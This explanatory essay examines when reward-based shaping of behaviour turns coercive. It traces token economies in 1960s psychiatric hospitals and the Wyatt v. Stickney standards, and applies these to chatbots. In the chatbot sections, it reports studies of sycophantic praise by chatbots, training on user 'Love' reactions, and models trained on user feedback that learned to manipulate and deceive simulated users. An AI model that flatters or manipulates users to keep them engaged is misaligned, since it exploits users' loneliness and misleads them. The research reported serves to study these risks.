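# When an AI system shaping user behaviour becomes coercive conditioning

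## How rewards shape behaviour, and what makes that coercive

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an action change how often a person or animal repeats it. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner worked out many of its rules from the 1930s on, mainly with rats and pigeons. From the 1960s, staff in psychiatric hospitals and prisons, and therapists treating children, applied those rules to people in their charge. Courts, regulators and the profession itself then had to decide when this became coercive. Chatbots raise the question again because the company behind a chatbot largely controls whether users get an answer, praise, affection, further access or nothing in response to what they type. These consequences can change what users do, whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

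### Learning from consequences

A hypothetical case from *Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance*, a 2024 primer for behaviour analysts, illustrates most of the basic terms. A client in a training programme earns tokens for folding towels and exchanges them during the day for time on a video game. If the client folds more towels because of the tokens, the tokens are a reinforcer, which is anything that makes a behaviour more frequent when it follows that behaviour. The tokens are also contingent, because the client gets them only by folding. Game time that staff gave out every afternoon, whether or not the client folded any towels, would be noncontingent.

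Reinforcement increases a behaviour, and punishment decreases it. OpenStax's *6.3 Operant Conditioning*, a section of a free psychology textbook, explains that "positive" means adding something and "negative" means taking something away, so neither word implies praise or blame. Giving a client a token for folding a towel is therefore positive reinforcement. A supervisor who nags until the client starts folding is using negative reinforcement, because the end of the nagging strengthens the folding. If the client throws a towel, a scolding is positive punishment and a fine of two tokens is negative punishment. Behaviour analysts call an unpleasant event that suppresses behaviour an aversive, a term that covers anything from a scolding to an electric shock.

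If the tokens stop, the client will probably keep folding for a while, then fold less and eventually hardly at all, a decline called extinction.

If a client has never folded a towel, staff can't reward folding, so they reward smaller steps first. They give a token for picking up a towel. Once the client does that reliably, they give one only for a single fold, and later only for a fully folded towel. Skinner used this method, called shaping, to teach pigeons to walk in figures of eight and play ping-pong. The learner doesn't need to know where the steps lead or agree to the last one in advance.

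The tokens have no value of their own. They work because they can be exchanged for a back-up reinforcer, in this case the video game. A programme based on this exchange is called a token economy. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), a paper on autism and learning, reports that meta-analyses find large effects for token economies in classrooms. It also cites a review of 96 published studies, only 18 of which described every main component fully enough for someone else to repeat the programme. So there is good reason to think that tokens change behaviour on average, but much less evidence about which arrangement of them produces the effect.

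A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which responses earn a reward and when. Rewarding every response teaches a new behaviour fastest. Once the behaviour is learned, trainers often switch to rewarding only some responses, and the pattern of responses then depends on which schedule they choose.

| Schedule | Rule for the client | Usual result, according to OpenStax |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A token after every tenth towel | Fast work, with a pause after each token |
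| Variable ratio | A token after ten towels on average, sometimes after two, sometimes after thirty | Fast, steady work; gambling pays out in this way |
| Fixed interval | A token for the first towel folded once four minutes have passed | A moderate pace, with long pauses after each token |
| Variable interval | A token for the first towel folded after an unpredictable wait, four minutes on average | A moderate, steady pace |

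Intermittent rewards also leave behind a habit that outlasts them. A client who has had a token for every towel can tell at once that the tokens have stopped, but a client used to occasional tokens may not, because an hour without one is normal. After rewards ended on some intermittent schedules, laboratory pigeons have responded as many as 10,000 more times before more or less stopping.

### Why a shortage comes first

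A reinforcer works only on someone who is at least a little short of it. Tokens for video games, for example, will do little for a client who can already play at any time. Behaviour analysts call an event that changes how much a person wants something a motivating operation. *Analyzing motivating functions of consumer behavior* illustrates this with water. Going without water makes it an effective reward and brings out behaviour that has led to a drink before, and drinking a lot reverses both effects.

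Deprivation means keeping someone short of a good so that it works as a reinforcer. A reward programme can therefore begin by taking things away. The 2024 primer lists five ways staff could get more towels from a client who works for tokens. They could stop the client from playing video games outside the programme, so that tokens become the only way to play. They could restrict television, music and computer time, leaving the client fewer other things to enjoy. They could halve the average wait for a token from four minutes to two. They could offer longer play or better games. Or they could require two extra pieces of work before each exchange. According to the analysis the primer follows, each change should raise the client's rate of work.

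The list is technical advice and makes no moral distinctions. Better games and quicker tokens improve the client's day, while cutting off the television makes the rest of the day worse so that the programme seems better by comparison. Either method could increase the number of towels the client folds, so counting towels would not show which one was used. Judging whether the programme is coercive requires knowing what the client had before it started. In some of the first hospital token economies, in the 1960s, patients had to use tokens to buy things they might have expected to get for free.

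### What a chatbot can give or withhold

When someone types to a chatbot, their sentences are the behaviour and the chatbot's replies are the consequences. *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, a 1955 paper by the Harvard psychologist William Verplanck, described a successful attempt to apply operant conditioning to ordinary conversation between two people by reinforcing statements of opinion. Verplanck assumed that remarks that look very different can belong to one simple class of behaviour. If that is right, a listener could make confidences or compliments more frequent by rewarding them as a class, whatever their wording.

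A chatbot's simplest reinforcer is its reply. The reply normally follows every message within seconds, which amounts to continuous reinforcement of sending messages.

Praise is a less certain case. It counts as a reinforcer only if the behaviour it follows becomes more frequent, even though people habitually call it a reward. In *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, praise worked for two of six preschool children on tasks they already knew. When the researchers tried four of the children on a new task, it worked for none of them. Adults alone with a chatbot may respond quite differently, but that would need to be tested.

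In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how freely chatbots praise users. They gave language models contributions of known quality from invented users of varying ability, scored the praise in each reply, and subtracted the amount justified by the contribution's quality and the user's expected ability. Praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its replies on chemistry and 41.9% of those on moral questions, where users have no answer key to check the praise against. Praise given as readily for weak work as for good work is a poor way to teach people to reason better. If it reinforces anything, it most likely reinforces sending another message, but the researchers did not measure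 whether users did that.

A chatbot's warmth and attention can be contingent, meaning that they vary with what the user does. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real transcripts to infer the pattern in a chatbot's responses. It covers companion apps, which are chatbot products built to act as a friend or romantic partner. In exploratory comparisons, one of these apps, Replika, offered more advice to users who were strongly attached to the chatbot. This is a contingency of a sort, but transcripts alone are unlikely to show whether the extra advice deepens the attachment.

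Control over access can also shape behaviour. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) lists subscription tiers, paywalls, refusals and silent model updates among the outside forces that shape a user's relationship with a chatbot. Other people decide all of these, mostly out of the user's sight, and an operator could tie any of them to the user's conduct.

The shortage that makes such things rewarding often exists before the user opens the app. Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, found that loneliness was common in the stories of people addicted to companion chatbots. One wrote that they "felt loved and cared for". No company had to take away these users' friends, the way staff lock up a client's television, but the users may be just as ready as that client to work for the reward.

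### Training the model and conditioning the user

Reinforcement learning, a standard method for training AI models, differs from conditioning, though it borrows its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of the model's outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In operant conditioning, the reinforcer is an event in a person's life that changes how that person behaves. A company can use either method without the other.

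An experiment at Meta shows how rewards from users can shape a chatbot's behaviour during training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The team trained a second model to predict which replies would earn a heart, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's training reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. Its tone became bubblier and its helpfulness score fell. Since people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, heavy training on hearts could also teach the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

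In behavioural terms, the users had shaped the chatbot. Influence can also run the other way. Meta's researchers chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Training a model to earn hearts may therefore produce replies that bring people back, even if nobody designed a reinforcement schedule for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulation that models trained on artificial users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn to manipulate those users. The paper attributes this to the imperfect feedback, so a different training algorithm would not fix it.

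Evidence that real users change is more limited. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) provide the best of it in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an AI talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the affirming group than in the neutral group. People in the affirming group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 participants tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the affirming AI.

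These effects are small and do not demonstrate conditioning. The affirming AI agreed with people whatever they said, so its approval did not depend on any particular behaviour. A proper test would make the AI's warmth depend on a specific behaviour, then measure whether that behaviour increases and whether it declines once the warmth is withdrawn.

Chat logs cannot show whether an AI system's replies shape users' habits. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 users of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that people settled into fixed ways of phrasing their requests within a few sessions. They make no causal claim, and the habits may have come from the replies or from convenience.

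### Engagement and coercion

In *Co-Creative Vulnerability* (2026), James Morgan and Margareta Ackerman argue that commercial chatbots already use operant mechanisms to keep people talking. They name excessive affirmation, constant responsiveness, and conversations that always continue. They point to a financial motive, since investors want to see growing daily use, and they expect chatbot companies to follow social media companies, which learned to hold attention whether or not it benefited users. Companies therefore have a reason to prolong a conversation after the user's task is done. Morgan and Ackerman think the danger is greatest in creative work, because people who share half-formed ideas have to suspend judgement and ask for feedback, and so give compliments more weight.

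This position paper reports no experiment but proposes user studies that would test its claims. Its argument about incentives is plausible, and the Meta experiment lends it some support, but its psychology is less rigorous. Morgan and Ackerman compare chatbots to games and social media, which keep people engaged with unpredictable rewards. But most of the mechanisms they list reward users every time, and behaviour rewarded every time fades fastest when the rewards stop. To support their claim that the conditioning is deliberate, they cite a 1966 paper by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA. That paper can hardly be evidence about the design of commercial products sixty years later.

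Even if Morgan and Ackerman are right about the mechanism, a user who stays too long for the compliments is not obviously being coerced. A working definition of coercive conditioning is shaping people's conduct by controlling something they need or are owed, when they cannot reasonably refuse or leave. What they are owed depends on a baseline of what they were entitled to or would have had anyway, and philosophers disagree about how to set it. The definition covers a client who folds towels on a locked ward to earn supper, but not one who folds them for extra game time and goes home at four o'clock.

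## The hospital token economies at Anna and Patton

In November 1961 the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up what became known as the first token economy, on a women's ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Most of the patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Their median age was about 50, and their median time in hospital was about 16 years. *The Use of Variable Ratio Reinforcement in a Token Program* (Prosser, 1974) describes the usual long-stay ward as a place where staff in effect rewarded patients for doing little or nothing. Ayllon and Azrin wanted to undo the resulting apathy by rewarding the women with tokens for being active.

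The women earned tokens for activities that benefited themselves, such as dressing, making their beds and eating without help. They also earned tokens for work that kept the hospital running, including mopping and waxing floors, serving meals, washing dishes, answering the telephone and keeping ward records. Some worked off the ward in the laundry or the laboratory. Hühn (2025) reports in *Ökonomisierung des Verhaltens*, a German history of the American token economies, that so many colleagues visited during the project's six years that people began copying it while it was still running. By 1968 there were 48 such projects in the United States.

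### What the tokens bought

Ayllon and Azrin needed goods that the women would work for, and they found them by watching what the women already did. *Of Rights and Reinforcers* (Wexler, 1974), a law professor's study of these programmes, quotes their account. Some patients hid belongings under their mattresses, where other patients and staff could not get at them. Some hid in odd corners of the ward for privacy. Some often went to see the social worker or the psychologist. The women could then use tokens to buy the key to a locked cabinet, a portable screen to put in front of the bed, the use of a bedroom with a door, or an appointment with the social worker or psychologist.

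The reasoning came from the psychologist David Premack, whose principle says that access to an activity people freely do more often can reinforce one they do less often. A child who would rather play than read will read more if they have to finish a chapter before playing. Patients at Anna often hid things and rarely mopped, so access to a good hiding place could reinforce mopping.

The principle depends only on how often people do something, so a frequent activity can serve as a reinforcer whether it is a pleasure, a habit or a need. But a reinforcer must be scarce, so the activity also had to stop being freely available. Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, report choosing activities that patients did often "when freely allowed". Under the programme the women had to use tokens to buy these activities, as well as walks, films, television,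 writing materials, a chair of their own and religious services.

Whether this made the women better or worse off depends on the baseline. A locked cabinet is a better place to keep belongings than a mattress, so compared with the week before, the programme offered something extra. But the women hid their things because the hospital gave them nowhere private to keep them, and the programme then required tokens for a private place. The appointments are harder to defend as an extra, since patients are in a psychiatric hospital partly to see such staff.

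Tokens also differed from wages in that Ayllon and Azrin did not want patients to trade them freely, because a woman who could get tokens from a friend would not need to do what the staff wanted.

### What happened when tokens came regardless of work

Ayllon and Azrin tested the programme in six experiments. In each, they measured the women's work under one rule, changed the rule, and then changed it back. If work falls when payment stops and recovers when payment resumes, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

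In one experiment, staff handed out tokens before the workday began, whether or not the women then worked. According to Prosser, the women stopped going to their jobs. Free tokens also reduced chores within the ward almost to zero. In another experiment, staff abolished tokens and gave everyone the goods for free. Only 10 of 36 women kept working, and they did less than before. They may have continued because they liked the attendants' company. Women would also give up a job they preferred for one that earned more tokens.

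The women with free tokens could still buy the screens and the outings, so comfort alone did not keep them working. They had worked because the comforts depended on it. Free tokens also ended the shortage that had made tokens worth earning, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes. Either way, the habit of work did not last once the women could get tokens without working. Ayllon and Azrin claimed only that their procedures maintained the behaviour while they were in effect.

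The tokens hardly affected washing, dressing and other self-care, however, so the programme controlled hospital chores better than the behaviour most obviously good for the patient. Staff also gave the women new instructions each time a rule changed. Alan Kazdin, a psychologist who reviewed the field repeatedly in the 1970s, pointed out that these instructions could account for some of the sudden changes in behaviour. An earlier experiment by Ayllon and Azrin, in which 18 women were supposed to pick up a knife, fork and spoon before entering the cafeteria, suggests how much effect instructions could have. Instructions alone produced between 40% and 70% compliance, and adding extra food as a reward raised this to between 90% and 100%.

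### From lockers to food and beds

Eight of the 44 women in the programme did not respond to it at all. Ayllon and Azrin suggested that these women were too apathetic to want anything the tokens could buy. Eating and sleeping were the only things they did often, so by the Premack principle, meals and beds were the only possible reinforcers. Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future programmes might have to control even those.

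The principle sets no limit on what staff may withhold. The less a patient wants, the more basic the goods that staff must withhold to get a response, so the most withdrawn patients face the harshest terms. The eight women may have failed to respond for other reasons, such as not understanding the rules of the scheme or being too ill to do the work, and taking away their supper would not have helped with either.

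Ayllon had already experimented with meals. In 1962 he and Eric Haughton made patients drop a coin into a can to enter the dining room. Later, two patients had to press separate buttons at the same moment to get the coin, and people who rarely spoke began talking to each other more as they worked out how. But a patient who could not manage the task, or find a partner for it, risked missing a meal.

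### A day at Patton

Several hospitals took up the suggestion about food and beds. Patton State Hospital in California ran a token economy from 1964 on two wards for long-stay psychotic patients, who moved up through an orientation group, a middle group and a ready-to-leave group. Wexler quotes a psychiatric technician's description of the orientation group, published in a nursing journal. Its dormitory met only the state's minimum standard, with no curtains and no bedspreads. Patients ate at a long, crowded table from sectioned plastic dishes, with one large spoon each. They could not wear their own clothes or leave the grounds, and the hospital restricted their visitors.

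In this group, a meal cost one token and so did permission to go to bed, so three meals and a night's sleep cost four tokens a day. A patient who earned three had to miss a meal or do without the bed, while one who earned six had two left to spend on other things. Clothes and toilet articles also cost tokens, so getting by took somewhat more than four a day.

Before the programme, the hospital had provided all of this free. The first four tokens only bought back what the patient used to have, so the programme could not leave anyone better off until the fifth. The same chore might earn the first token or the fifth, but a patient who turned down work for a fifth token went without a treat, while one who turned down all work went without breakfast, on a ward she could not simply leave. Under the working definition, the first four tokens were coercive and the later ones need not have been.

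The technician argued that prices were low and patients found it easy to earn enough for bare subsistence. That is a fair point about patients who were able and willing to work, but low prices didn't help a patient who had earned no tokens, and Patton did turn such patients away. Hühn describes a scene from a 1968 BBC documentary in which a woman tries to enter the dining room and the cashier demands two tokens. She has earned none all morning, so the cashier tells her she will have to go without lunch. In the next shot she is sitting calmly with a newspaper, and she receives a poker chip for reading it. Three meals at two tokens each and a one-token bed would have cost seven tokens a day.

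Some patients worked so much in the programme's early days that staff stopped paying them every time and moved them to a variable ratio schedule, giving praise when they didn't give a token. The hospital said it wanted to wean patients off tokens, which is sensible preparation for ordinary life. But unpredictable pay is harder to justify when a patient needs the next token for dinner.

When the programme began, patients told the nurses that the state was obliged to feed them and that barring them from the dining room was illegal. A federal court in Alabama took much the same view in 1972 in *Wyatt v. Stickney*, ruling that patients had a right to meals, beds and many of the other goods on sale at Anna and Patton.

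Richmond State Hospital in Indiana applied the method to court-committed patients with alcoholism who were not psychotic. Previously, these patients moved to an open ward with all available privileges after a week or so. Under the token economy, they had to pay for room and board and work their way up through two closed wards, then a third where they could buy permission to walk in the grounds. The programme plainly made patients earn what they had previously been given. Nobody had shown that they were too apathetic to respond to anything milder, which was the usual justification.

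### Did patients get better?

Tokens reliably changed what patients did on the ward. Winkler ran one of the better early tests with 66 women, most of them diagnosed with chronic schizophrenia, who had been in hospital for an average of twelve years. They earned tokens for behaviour such as coming to meals and attending morning exercises, and paid fines for some kinds of misconduct. Winkler's abstract, in Behaviorist Book Club's *Management of chronic psychiatric patients by a token reinforcement system*, describes three experiments. Staff briefly removed the tokens, then gave them out regardless of behaviour, and finally lifted the fines in one area while keeping them in another. Each time, the women went back towards their old behaviour, and Winkler concluded that the token procedures had caused the improvement.

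Such a result shows that a programme works while it is running, but it is weaker evidence of recovery, because a recovered patient should not slip back when the tokens stop. Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed the field in 1972 and found that gains often faded without tokens and that few programmes had prepared patients for life outside. Prosser tried to make the gains last by giving 36 long-stay men tokens for answering questions in a weekly quiz. The smaller the share of answers that had earned a token, the better the men kept up their answering once tokens stopped. This agrees with the laboratory findings on intermittent rewards, but taking part in a quiz is very different from living independently.

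Studies with comparison groups had mixed results. At Patton, Halmuth Schaefer and Patrick Martin randomly assigned patients either to earn tokens for specific behaviour or to receive them without earning them. Both groups lived on the same ward and were praised for good behaviour. After three months, the nursing staff thought the patients who had to earn their tokens seemed less apathetic. This is good evidence that having to earn the tokens mattered, although the nurses may well have known who was in which group.

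The advantage of contingent tokens may not last. In *A controlled evaluation of token economy procedures with chronic schizophrenic patients* (1977), they brought immediate improvement in three areas of behaviour. The control group improved more slowly but steadily over the next 15 months, until the difference had gone. The researchers suspected that much of the change came from suggestions and instructions to the nurses, who may have treated patients differently once someone expected the patients to improve.

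Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz reported the strongest evidence of lasting benefit in *Psychosocial Treatment of Chronic Mental Patients* (1977). They followed three groups of 28 severely disabled long-stay patients for several years. One group lived in a token economy that also taught social and practical skills, another in a therapeutic community where patients shared responsibility for running the ward, and the third in an ordinary state hospital. More than nine in ten of the token group left and stayed out for at least 90 days, compared with about seven in ten from the therapeutic community and fewer than half from the state hospital. Most of those who left went to supervised homes. The same staff ran the first two programmes, so better staff cannot explain the gap between them, but the skills teaching might explain at least part of it.

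A small Canadian follow-up was less encouraging. *A follow-up study of a token economy program at Selkirk hospital* (Matas, 1972) compared 19 former token-economy patients with a matched group from traditional wards. The only significant overall difference was that the token group reported more discomfort from their symptoms. With so few patients and so many measures, this could easily be chance, but the study found no sign that the tokens had helped people cope outside the hospital.

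Dickerson, Tenhula and Green-Paden reviewed 13 controlled studies in 2005. They concluded that token economies increase everyday skills in people with schizophrenia, but that most of the studies had serious flaws and came from a period when hospital care was very different. That seems about right. There is good evidence that token economies improve functioning on the ward, but the evidence that they help people recover depends heavily on Paul and Lentz.

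### Chores, quiet and the alternative

Critics complained that the programmes saved hospitals money on staff and made wards easier to run, whether or not patients recovered. The records partly support this. Hühn notes that Ayllon and Azrin analysed all six of their experiments in terms of work performed. John Atthowe and Leonard Krasner, who ran a token economy for 60 men, aimed to change behaviour that others judged apathetic, overly dependent, harmful or "annoying". Violence and noise decreased on Winkler's ward. Other patients no doubt welcomed that too, but a quieter ward does not show that patients' health improved.

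The programmes' defenders could reply that someone who has sat idle for 16 years may gain a good deal from a routine and a simple job. Wexler takes this argument seriously, but cites a 1972 review that cast considerable doubt on traditional "work therapy". Some of the changes in Atthowe and Krasner's patients also went beyond chores. They went out on passes more often and talked to one another more, although the programme did not give them tokens for talking, and they could eventually earn their way off tokens. The objection to the programmes is strongest where patients had to earn tokens to eat by doing work the hospital needed done.

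The psychologist George Fairweather showed that a hospital could motivate patients without charging them for meals. At a Veterans Administration hospital in Palo Alto, California, in the early 1960s, he put patients into small groups that had to solve practical problems together and make recommendations about their own members. Food and beds were free, and patients received more spending money and more passes to leave the hospital as they took on more responsibility. They were discharged sooner than patients on a traditional ward, but many came back. Fairweather then helped a group of patients move into a shared lodge, where they ran a cleaning and gardening business, and they spent far more time out of hospital than a comparison group did.

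Fairweather's programme still used contingent rewards, so it is not an argument against incentives in general. It also relied on patients who would take part in a group, and it may not have helped the eight women at Anna much. But it undermines the claim that long-stay patients in general will work only if their food depends on it.

Token economies declined as the large hospitals emptied. In *The Token Economy*, a favourable short history, Liberman (2000) puts the peak at 110 programmes in the United States and western Europe, and blames the decline on cost, the difficulty of training staff to be consistent, and resistance from professionals with a different view of mental illness. Rewards that worked in open settings were also hard to find, because a patient who can walk to a shop has much less reason to earn a token for a snack.

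*Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* reports that the Schizophrenia Patient Outcomes Research Team, an American group that writes treatment recommendations, still considers token economies appropriate for long-term inpatients. According to the review, these programmes should avoid punishment and operate in a safe environment where patients have access to basic amenities. A hospital that followed this advice could still sell extra outings or a private television for tokens, but it would have to give everyone meals and a bed.

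## Wyatt v. Stickney: goods a patient may not be made to earn

In April 1972 Frank Johnson, a federal judge in Alabama, ruled that patients in two state psychiatric hospitals had a right to many of the goods that patients at Anna and Patton had to buy with tokens. *Wyatt v. Stickney* (Tucker, 2021), a history of the case by a lawyer who represented the patients from 1992, traces it to a cut in Alabama's cigarette tax, which paid for mental health services. Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa dismissed staff, and some of them sued, arguing that patients would get inadequate treatment. Johnson held that the layoffs alone could not support a federal suit, so one employee added her nephew, Ricky Wyatt, as a plaintiff. Wyatt was fifteen and had no mental illness. A juvenile court had sent him to Bryce to improve his behaviour, and he slept there on wet floors and spent time locked in a room like a cell.

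Bryce had about 5,200 patients. To treat their mental illnesses, it employed one clinical psychologist with a doctorate, three doctors with some psychiatric training and two qualified social workers. In March 1971 Johnson ruled that people whom the state confines for treatment have a constitutional right to treatment that gives them a realistic chance of recovering or improving. Without such treatment, the state would be taking away their liberty for a purpose it did not pursue. He gave Alabama six months to comply. When it failed, he heard evidence from leading mental health experts and wrote detailed requirements, many of which the two sides had already accepted.

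### What every patient was to have

In *Wyatt v. Stickney*, Johnson (1972) set out 35 standards for Bryce and for Searcy, the state's other psychiatric hospital. He called them medical and constitutional minimums, and warned that a shortage of money would not excuse a failure to meet them. Many cover goods that the earlier token economies had sold or withheld.

| Good | Earlier token economies | Alabama standard of 1972 | Exceptions |
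|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | One token each at Patton | Satisfying menus that meet national dietary allowances | None |
| Bed | One token a night at Patton | A comfortable bed with clean linen | None |
| Private storage | Key to a locked cabinet on sale at Anna | A closet or locker for each patient | None |
| Privacy at night | Screen on sale at Anna | Screens or curtains, and no more than six people to a room | None |
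| Worship | Services on sale at Anna | Available to every patient who wants it | None |
| Exercise and fresh air | Walks on sale at Anna | Exercise several times a week and regular time outdoors | Medical reasons, for time outdoors |
| Own clothes | Forbidden to new patients at Patton | A right to wear them | A professional finds them dangerous or unsuited to the treatment |
| Visitors | Restricted for new patients at Patton | The same rights as in other public hospitals | A written order from the professional in charge of the patient's treatment plan |

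Clothes and visits were less protected than meals and beds because a professional could restrict them for therapeutic reasons. A psychologist could have tried to write a patient's plan that made visits depend on good conduct, but would have had to renew the order at each review and could not have restricted visits from lawyers or private doctors.

The standard on food requires, without conditions, that patients eat in the dining room and that their diet meet the recommended allowances. Turning away a patient who had no tokens would breach that duty, whether or not the staff thought of it as punishment. The standard also forbids staff to deny a nutritionally adequate diet as punishment, but that rule alone would leave a gap, because staff at Patton could have replied that they were punishing nobody and that a patient without tokens had simply failed to buy lunch.

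Patients also had a right to "the least restrictive conditions necessary to achieve the purposes of commitment". Wexler took this to mean, in line with an earlier federal appeals case, that patients who could safely walk in the grounds must be free to do so. On that reading, a programme like Richmond's, which put such patients on closed wards and made them earn permission to go out, would be unlawful. So would one that released patients only after they had saved a set number of tokens. Wexler acknowledged that behaviourists could use the same wording to argue that if the purpose of commitment is treatment, and patients improve only when they have to earn their walks, then making them do so is necessary. He thought this distorted the principle, although the wording allows it.

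### Hospital work, aversives and outside review

Johnson had found that unpaid work with no therapeutic value helped erode patients' self-esteem at Bryce. Under his standards, the hospitals could not require patients to do work that kept the hospital running, or make privileges or release depend on it. Patients could volunteer for such work, but the hospital then had to pay them the federal minimum wage and could not put those wages toward the cost of their stay. These standards would have ended most of the work that the women at Anna did for tokens.

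Staff could still require patients to make their own beds and to do therapeutic tasks that were part of their treatment plan and did not help maintain the hospital. The ban on tying privileges to work covered only hospital work, so it did not stop staff from rewarding a withdrawn patient with an outing for joining a conversation. Wages could also still depend on work, so a patient who refused to mop the floor would not be paid for it but would still get supper.

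Johnson barred the hospitals from using aversive conditioning, lobotomy or electroconvulsive therapy unless the patient gave express and informed consent after consulting a lawyer or another person of the patient's choice. A companion order, also called *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), set stricter terms for Partlow, a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities. An aversive programme at Partlow needed the approval of a human rights committee, the consent of a guardian or next of kin, and the consent of the resident, if able to give it. Staff could use electric shock only to prevent self-mutilation that might do permanent damage, only after other methods had failed, and only on the superintendent's direct order.

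Johnson appointed a seven-member human rights committee for each of the two hospitals. The committees were to review all research proposals and rehabilitation programmes, presumably including any new token economy, and could consult independent specialists at the state's expense. They were also to help patients who complained that staff had violated their rights, whereas patients at Patton had been left to argue the law with the nurses themselves. Each hospital had to give patients the standards in language they understood and post a copy on every ward.

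### Wexler's inference

*Wyatt* did not ban token economies, although it is often described as having done so. No token economy appears to have been running in the Alabama institutions, and nobody asked Johnson to rule on one. His orders bound only Alabama's authorities. The Partlow order permitted "time out" from rewarding activities in "behavior-shaping programs" under close professional supervision, but prohibited locking residents up alone. When Wexler wrote in 1974, he knew of only one lawsuit against an actual reward programme, and it concerned federal prisoners in Missouri.

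Wexler concluded that *Wyatt* had made the usual rewards unavailable. Using meals as rewards depends on deprivation, because it works only if patients cannot otherwise count on a meal. Wexler complained that therapists who advertised their methods as non-punitive tended to leave this out. If the law guarantees every patient a good regardless of conduct, staff can no longer create the shortage. Johnson's list of guaranteed goods overlapped heavily with the rewards used in token economies. A hospital under such an order could therefore use a good as a reward only if patients had no right to it.

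Many possible rewards lie above that baseline. Wexler mentions extra money, mail-order goods and conjugal visits. He also mentions feeding kittens and having eggs soft-boiled instead of hard-boiled, both of which researchers had found long-stay patients would work for. Patients have no legal right to a soft-boiled egg, so staff can use it as a reward without withholding anything patients are owed. Wexler thought staff could offer such a reward even without the patient's formal consent, because a patient who ignored the offer would be no worse off.

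Because Alabama had no token economy, Wexler considered whether a later court might limit these rights to patients in hospitals without one. He thought this unlikely. Johnson had called the standards minimums and ordered the state to implement every one, which makes an unwritten exception for reward programmes hard to justify.

The baseline also helps separate coercion from strong temptation. Wexler, in *Reflections on the Legal Regulation of Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* (1975), pointed out that American courts accept guilty pleas as voluntary even when the defendant's main motive is to avoid a long prison sentence. He concluded that, in law, "coercion" means pressure considered unfair, whatever its strength. A patient's longing to go home would not by itself invalidate her agreement to a treatment, but a threat to withhold privileges if she refused would be unfair.

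This seems right, but much depends on who sets the baseline. The women at Anna in 1961 had no court order giving them lockers. Judged only by the legal rights courts recognised at the time, selling them the key to a cabinet might have passed as a fair offer. Johnson's order changed that judgement by changing what a hospital owed its patients, even though the cabinet, the price and the patient's need for privacy were the same.

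### A private room and a blended dinner

The hardest case for the baseline is a treatment that succeeded. Wexler retells a therapist's 1973 report on LM, a 33-year-old woman in hospital for the third time with severe psychotic depression. LM was extremely obese, and both she and her therapist thought this was the main reason she felt worthless and got on badly with other people. Diets and conventional therapy had failed. Six months into her stay, LM and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens for losing weight and could spend them only on renting a private room.

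The therapist chose the room because LM had told staff several times that the worst moment of her day was undressing for bed in a bare dormitory, in front of five other women. The therapist reported that the plan worked, that LM lost a lot of weight and kept it off, that her depression lifted, and that she left the hospital and was doing well.

Under Johnson's standards, LM would have had a screen or a curtain from the start. Wexler accepted that she would then presumably have had less reason to lose weight. But the standards allowed six patients to a room, so a private room would still have been above the baseline, and the therapist could have offered much the same bargain with a weaker reward. It is unclear how much weaker, because LM might have wanted her own room even with a screen or curtain. One success without a comparison also cannot show that the tokens caused the weight loss, let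 alone that the missing curtain was essential.

LM's agreement to the plan makes it much easier to defend than the charge for breakfast at Patton. But much of the reward's appeal came from relief from a nightly humiliation that the hospital could have ended by putting up a curtain. The humiliation would have continued for LM if she had failed to lose weight, and for other women in the dormitory who felt as she did even if she succeeded. If patients are owed privacy, a good result for one of them does not entitle the hospital to keep making patients earn it.

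Wexler's other example concerns a therapist who had previously made patients earn their meals. *Wyatt* seemed to require nutritious food for everyone, so the therapist put all the courses of a meal into a blender and served the mush free. Patients who wanted flavorful food, with the meat and vegetables separate, still had to spend tokens. Wexler describes this as grudging compliance. He tells it as an anecdote and doesn't name the therapist.

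Blending the food probably would not have complied in Alabama, because Johnson required menus to be "satisfying and nutritionally adequate", and blended food meets only the second requirement. Still, the practice shows how a guaranteed minimum can fail. If a rule specifies only a measurable quantity, such as nutrients, whoever controls the supply can make the free version as unpleasant as the rule allows and then make people earn the ordinary one.

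A principle that would rule this out came from Ayllon, one of the inventors of the token economy. He had once made patients drop a coin into a can to enter the dining room. Thirteen years later, in *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* (1975), he accepted that food, lodging, privacy and access to the grounds were a minimum. Rewards should come on top of that minimum. If every patient has a bed, for instance, staff can reward a patient with a choice of rooms. If everyone may make one telephone call a week, a patient who likes to talk can earn more.

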